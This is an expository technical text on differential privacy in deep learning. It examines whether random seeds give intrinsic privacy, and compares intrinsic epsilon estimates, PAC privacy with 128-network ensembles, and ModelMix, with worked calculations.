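A failed attack does not rule out a better one. Differential privacy instead limits what any attacker can learn. A randomized training method $\mathcal A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

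$$P\big(\mathcal A(S)\in E\big)\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(\mathcal A(S')\in E\big)+\delta$$

for every two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record and every set $E$ of possible networks. With $\varepsilon=1$, including one person's record can make any outcome at most 2.72 times as likely, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. If both numbers are zero, the record has no effect on the probabilities at all.

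The definition also limits membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether an example was in the training data. An attacker who starts with a 50% chance of being right can guess correctly with probability at most $1-(1-\delta)/(1+e^\varepsilon)$ (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026, *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*). For a very small $\delta$, the limit is 52.5% at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 73.1% at $\varepsilon=1$. At $\varepsilon=8$ it is 99.97%, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing, though real attacks may succeed much less often.

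The Gaussian mechanism is a standard way to achieve differential privacy. It computes a result $f(S)$ and adds normally distributed noise to it. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity $\Delta$, the furthest that changing one record can move the result:

$$\Delta=\max_{S,S'}\lVert f(S)-f(S')\rVert_2,\qquad \sigma\ge\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}\;\Delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

The formula holds for $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a disease. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$ the noise needs a standard deviation of 9.7. A true count of 3,000 would usually be published as a number between 2,980 and 3,020, which is close enough to be useful.

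Nobody knows how to calculate how far one training example can move a deep network's final weights. DP-SGD, the usual method for protecting training data, therefore clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds noise at every training step. Both changes lower accuracy, so it would help if ordinary training already supplied some of the noise.

### Effects of a new seed and of one record

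Hyland and Tople (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested this idea. They assume that the attacker has the final weights and knows the recipe, but not the seed. Their four tasks each have two classes:

- airplanes and birds from CIFAR-10, with 9,000 training images
- handwritten threes and fives, with 10,397 training images
- people with incomes above and below $50,000, with 29,305 training records
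- two types of forest, with 378,783 training records

The researchers reduced each image to 50 numbers. For every task, they trained logistic regression, whose loss has a single lowest region, and a network with one hidden layer of 8 or 10 neurons. They ran each of the eight combinations between 9,800 and 25,700 times, for a total of about 138,000 runs.

Hyland and Tople measured the effect of one record by replacing it with a copy of another and retraining with the same seed, so the mini-batches differed only where the replaced record would have appeared. They measured the effect of the seed by keeping the data fixed and changing either the data order alone or both the order and the starting weights.

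Changing the seed almost always moved the final weights further than changing one record did. This was true even when the starting weights were fixed and only the order of the data varied, and the effect was larger when the starting weights varied too. For the networks, though, changing one record moved the weights about as far as changing the seed in a few cases. Hyland and Tople suspect that the record in these cases appeared near the start of training, which fits the extreme sensitivity of the first steps in deeper networks.

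### Intrinsic epsilon

Hyland and Tople then treated training itself as a Gaussian mechanism. They assumed that the final weights equal a fixed vector, which depends on the data, plus normally distributed noise from the seed. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of this noise in each weight, rearranging the earlier formula gives an "intrinsic" epsilon:

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}\;\Delta}{\sigma}.$$

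They set $\delta$ to $1/N^2$, where $N$ is the number of training records. For logistic regression, they used two values of sensitivity. One is a proven upper bound of $2kL\eta/B$ for $k$ epochs, learning rate $\eta$, mini-batches of $B$ examples and a gradient length of at most $L$. The other is the largest change they measured, which was between about a third and a fifth of the bound. The networks have no such bound, so the values for them use only the measured change.

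| Task | Logistic regression, proven bound | Logistic regression, measured change | Network, measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes and birds | 23.10 | 4.19 | 65.9 |
| Threes and fives | 18.17 | 4.22 | 66.0 |
| Income | 9.77 | 2.13 | 87.1 |
| Forest type | 3.95 | 1.25 | 42.9 |

For airplanes and birds, $\delta$ is $1/9{,}000^2\approx1.23\times10^{-8}$, which makes the square root 6.07. For logistic regression, the largest measured change was 0.057 and the seed noise was 0.083, so $\varepsilon\approx6.07\times0.057/0.083=4.17$. The value in the table is slightly higher because it comes from unrounded figures. For the network, the largest measured change was 4.813 and the seed noise was 0.443, so $\varepsilon\approx65.9$.

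### Why a larger distance does not hide the record

For the networks, an epsilon of 66 offers no useful protection, even though a new seed moved the weights further than one record did. The distance between the weights from two seeds adds up small differences in all of them, but an attacker can ignore differences in every direction except the one in which the record moves the weights.

The network for airplanes and birds has 521 weights. If the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 0.443, two runs with different seeds typically end about $0.443\times\sqrt{2\times521}\approx14.3$ apart, three times the largest effect of one record, which is 4.813. But the standard deviation in any single direction is still only 0.443. The record's effect is almost eleven times that, so an attacker who knew its direction could easily detect it.

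Under the same assumption, the best possible attacker's success rate is a more direct measure than epsilon. If the weights follow two normal distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\Delta$ apart, this rate is $\Phi(\Delta/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With the largest measured changes, it is 53% to 64% for the four logistic regressions and over 99.8% for all four networks. Seed noise could therefore protect the training data of a simple linear model, but it fails for networks with only a few hundred weights.

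Comparing distances is even less informative for ResNet-18, which has eleven million weights. If seed noise had the same size in every weight, two seeds would be about 4,700 standard deviations apart. A record that moved the weights by ten standard deviations would be easy to detect, even though that shift is only about a five-hundredth of the distance between seeds.

### Adding only the missing noise

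Intrinsic noise might still reduce the amount that a defender has to add. Variances of independent noise add up, so if the Gaussian mechanism requires $\sigma_{\text{target}}$ and the seed already supplies $\sigma_i$, the defender needs to add only

$$\sigma_{\text{add}}=\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{target}}^2-\sigma_i^2}.$$

For the logistic regression on airplanes and birds, $\varepsilon=1$ requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.346. Randomness from the seed supplies about a quarter of that, 0.083, but reduces the noise that must be added by only 3%, to 0.336, because the variances add rather than the standard deviations.

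The gains in accuracy were correspondingly small. At $\varepsilon=1$, Hyland and Tople gained between 0.06 and 0.67 percentage points over adding all the noise when they used the measured sensitivity, and at most 0.20 points when they used the proven bound. They did not test the method on the networks, because the noise needed to protect the networks would have made them useless.

### Weaknesses of the estimate

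Hyland and Tople use their values only to compare the effect of a record with the effect of the seed. They say the values are not a privacy guarantee. The Gaussian formula applies only to values below 1, and all twelve values are at least 1.

The assumption of normally distributed noise is also hard to justify for networks. Tests on individual weights mostly found no clear departure from a normal distribution, but the formula requires all the weights together to be normally distributed, with the same spread in every direction. Random starting weights also put the hidden neurons in a random order, which adds to the measured noise. An attacker can remove this part of the noise by sorting the neurons, so it doesn't protect the training data.

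Differential privacy must hold for every possible record, including one unlike any in the dataset, but the experiments measured sensitivity using only some of the records in four datasets. The largest effect found tends to grow as more records are tested, and Hyland and Tople say that they probably underestimated the sensitivity slightly. A few records also had much larger effects than the rest, so the average effect of a record is a poor guide to how well the seed protects a patient with a rare condition.

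Longer training made the problem worse for the networks because the effect of one record grew faster than the seed noise did. Hyland and Tople therefore stopped training early, before the networks overfitted, whereas the 500-epoch recipes for CIFAR-10 do not stop early.

The largest network tested was a convolutional network with 1,448 weights, trained on all ten handwritten digits. Changing the seed again tended to move the weights further than changing one training record did. Weights from different seeds were nearly the same distance apart as random vectors of the same size, so the runs did not form clusters. ResNet-18 has about 7,600 times as many weights, and no experiment here measures its intrinsic epsilon.

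### Instability also amplifies the effect of one record

If changing a single bit of one weight is enough to produce a different network, leaving out one training image should be enough too. Two runs with the same seed, one with the image and one without, could differ as much as two runs with different seeds.

The intrinsic epsilon would then be extremely large. For 50,000 training images, setting $\delta=1/N^2$ makes the square root in the formula 6.61. If one record moves ResNet-18 as far as a new seed does, $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 4,700, so epsilon is about 31,000. This isn't proof that the network reveals its training data, because the calculation compares runs with the same seed.

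Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether a single weight ends training at 1 or −1. With a patient's record in the training data, heads leads to 1 and tails to −1. Removing the record swaps these outcomes, so for either toss the weight changes by 2, the largest possible change. But the weight is equally likely to be 1 or −1 with or without the record, so an attacker who sees the weight but doesn't know the toss can't tell whether the record was in the data.

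| | Heads | Tails | Chance of ending at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the record | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| Without the record | −1 | 1 | 50% |

An attacker who knows the result of the coin toss can tell immediately whether the record was there. With real networks, an attacker who has the seed and the other records could likewise train with and without the record and see which result matches the model's weights.

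A record can also be detectable when its effect on the weights is much smaller than the seed's. Suppose the seed's coin toss moves one weight by 100, while including the record always moves another weight from 0 to 0.001. An attacker can tell from the second weight whether the record was included.

Privacy depends on how the distribution of networks trained with a record differs from the distribution trained without it. Differential privacy is defined by this comparison, with probabilities taken over the random choices in training. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes a test that makes the same comparison by fixing the record and the rest of the data and training each network with a fresh seed. If the record and data are the worst possible choices, the test closely resembles the situation in differential privacy, and researchers use it to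 check private training methods.

### Comparing sets of runs

Xiao and Devadas (2022), in *PAC Privacy*, also deal with the difference between paired runs and distributions. They point out that two datasets can produce very similar distributions of networks even though individual runs reach different minima. Their method trains on both datasets with the same $k$ seeds. Instead of comparing results that share a seed, it pairs them in whatever way makes the total distance smallest:

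$$d_\pi(a,b)=\min_\pi\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert a_j-b_{\pi(j)}\rVert^2.$$

Here $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the results of seed $j$ on the two datasets, and $\pi$ is a reordering of the seeds. In the coin example, the results are (1, −1) with the record and (−1, 1) without it. Pairing results from the same coin toss gives an average squared distance of 4, while the best pairing gives 0.

Comparing the distributions this way would take far too many runs for ResNet-18. Its runs end so far apart in a space with eleven million dimensions that even the closest pair among a hundred would be distant. A large result could mean either that the distributions differ or that there were too few runs to cover them. Comparing one score for one record, as a membership attack does, takes far fewer runs but detects only differences that affect that score.

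### PAC privacy

Xiao and Devadas developed the matching method as part of probably approximately correct (PAC) privacy. Differential privacy's guarantee holds even for the worst possible dataset. PAC privacy instead limits how often an attacker can succeed at a chosen task, such as membership inference, when the training set is drawn at random in a known way.

The limit depends on the mutual information between the training set and whatever the defender releases, which measures how much one reveals about the other. If an attacker starts with a 50% chance and the mutual information is at most $B$, the success rate $p$ must satisfy

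$$p\ln(2p)+(1-p)\ln\big(2(1-p)\big)\le B.$$

To stay below $B$, the defender measures how much the output varies between training sets and adds noise in proportion. For a single number with standard deviation $s$ between training sets, noise with variance $s^2/(2B)$ is enough. If an unstable training method makes $s$ ten times larger, the standard deviation of the noise must also be ten times larger. Stable training is therefore an advantage in PAC privacy, whereas the argument for intrinsic privacy relies on variation between runs.

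Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025) show in *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* that this calculation wastes some of the privacy budget unless the output itself follows a bell curve. Networks that can reach several different minima are unlikely to meet that condition, so they may receive more noise than necessary.

### Private answers from 128 networks

Zhu and colleagues applied PAC privacy to a network's answers and kept the weights secret. They drew 128 subsets of the training data, with each example in exactly 64 of them, and trained one network on each subset. The network trained on one randomly chosen, secret subset answers the queries. For every query, the system compares the answers of all 128 networks to set how much noise to add, and it updates this calculation to account for what an attacker has learned from earlier answers.

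On CIFAR-10, the noisy answers were 87.79% accurate with a limit of $2^{-32}$ on the information revealed per query. The limits add up, so a million queries reveal at most $10^6\times2^{-32}\approx0.00023$. By the formula, membership inference then succeeds at most 51.08% of the time, however the attacker chooses the queries.

When all 128 networks agree, the answer reveals nothing about which subset is the secret, and the system adds no noise. But at this strict limit, if 127 networks answer "cat" and one answers "dog", the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of more than 5,000, while each vote has size 1. The released answer is then almost a coin toss between the two classes. High accuracy is possible only because the networks all agree on most images.

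The protection requires 128 training runs, and the network that produces the answers is trained on only half the data. The limit also assumes the subset is chosen at random, so unlike differential privacy, it does not hold for every possible dataset.

### How PAC privacy treats the seed

Zhu and colleagues fix the training seeds in advance and allow the defender to publish them. The attacker may know exactly which network each subset produces, and is uncertain only about which subset is secret. The protection comes entirely from the random choice of subset and the added noise, so leaking a training seed does not weaken it.

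In September 2026, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani extended the method to text in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*. They made 128 versions of the small language model GPT-2, each fine-tuned on a different half of the private documents. Their analysis assumes the attacker knows all 128 finished models, so they say nondeterminism in training neither needs to be controlled nor adds to the privacy guarantee.

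Language models usually pick each next word at random. If every model chose independently, models with nearly the same probabilities would often pick different words, and the system would add noise to cover disagreement caused only by these random choices. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani give all 128 models the same random numbers, so similar models usually pick the same word. At the same limit of $2^{-32}$, now per token, the system kept 74% of the benefit of fine-tuning.

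A model can repeat private text even when membership inference has a low success rate. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani planted a test phrase and forced models to memorize it. The system produced the phrase about equally often whether or not the secret model had memorized it, so an attacker who saw the phrase would learn almost nothing about membership but would still learn the phrase itself.

Xiao and Devadas also give a version for random training. Its simplest bound treats the seed as known to the attacker, so the seed again adds no protection. Only their method of matching sets of runs can account for the uncertainty a secret seed creates.

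### The cost of unstable training

Training is still unstable when the seeds are fixed, and it amplifies the difference between two subsets of images as it would any other difference. Reordering the same images causes nearly as much disagreement as using entirely new ones, so much of the disagreement that PAC privacy has to cover with noise may have little to do with what any particular image contributes.

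DuPlessie and Gao (2024), in *A Novel Review of Stability Techniques for Improved Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, measured how much accuracy ResNet-20 loses on CIFAR-10 when noise is added to its final weights to protect the training data. They trained copies from the same starting weights on different random subsets of the data and set the amount of noise by how much the copies differed. With ordinary mini-batch training, the noise lowered accuracy by 31.9 points.

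To make training more stable, they then started from a network pretrained on 5,000 images that they treated as public, removed 30% of the weights, limited the length of each update and used strong weight decay. Accuracy was only 76.1% before the noise was added, but the noise lowered it by just 3.6 points, to 72.5%. The accuracy of a linear classifier on features from a pretrained network fell even less, from 75.2% to 73.5%.

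In most experiments, DuPlessie and Gao removed most of the training randomness by computing each gradient from all the training images at once. The randomness of mini-batches would have obscured the effect of adding or removing ten examples, which supports the observation that seed effects exceed the effects of a few records. But this randomness did not reduce the noise they had to add.

A defender may also be able to reduce that noise by training several networks with fixed seeds on each subset and using their average, since the method of Zhu and colleagues accepts any deterministic training procedure. Averaging worked well for ResNet-14 when only the seeds changed, but it may help less across different subsets, as was the case for the chemistry networks of Prastalo and Jablonka.

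### ModelMix and augmentation

Some methods count training randomness towards differential privacy, but only alongside deliberate noise. The usual analysis of DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate update. Xiao, Wan and Devadas (2022), in *Differentially Private Deep Learning with ModelMix*, make those updates harder to interpret by randomly mixing earlier versions of the weights before each gradient step. They still clip the gradients and add noise, and in their analysis they count the uncertainty about the path of the weights as additional protection.

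With $\delta=10^{-5}$, ModelMix trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 to 70.4% accuracy at $\varepsilon=8$. Ordinary DP-SGD needed $\varepsilon=145.8$ for the same accuracy and reached only 56.1% at $\varepsilon=8$. With 2,000 public images, ModelMix reached 79.1% at $\varepsilon=6.1$, compared with $\varepsilon=111.2$ without the mixing. These are large improvements, but ResNet-20 can reach about 90% without privacy protection, and an epsilon of 6 or 8 is still a weak guarantee.

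Xiao and colleagues say that the same analysis can also account for data augmentation. If the program randomly crops and flips a person's image, the attacker doesn't know which version produced a given gradient. This uncertainty can strengthen the privacy guarantee because the deliberately added noise blurs the differences between the versions.

Augmentation alone gives no reasonable worst-case guarantee, according to Xiao and colleagues. All 162 versions of a CIFAR-10 image come from the same original, and if that image is unusual, they might all push some weight in the same direction. Choosing among the versions at random would then change the size of the push without hiding that the image was in the training data.
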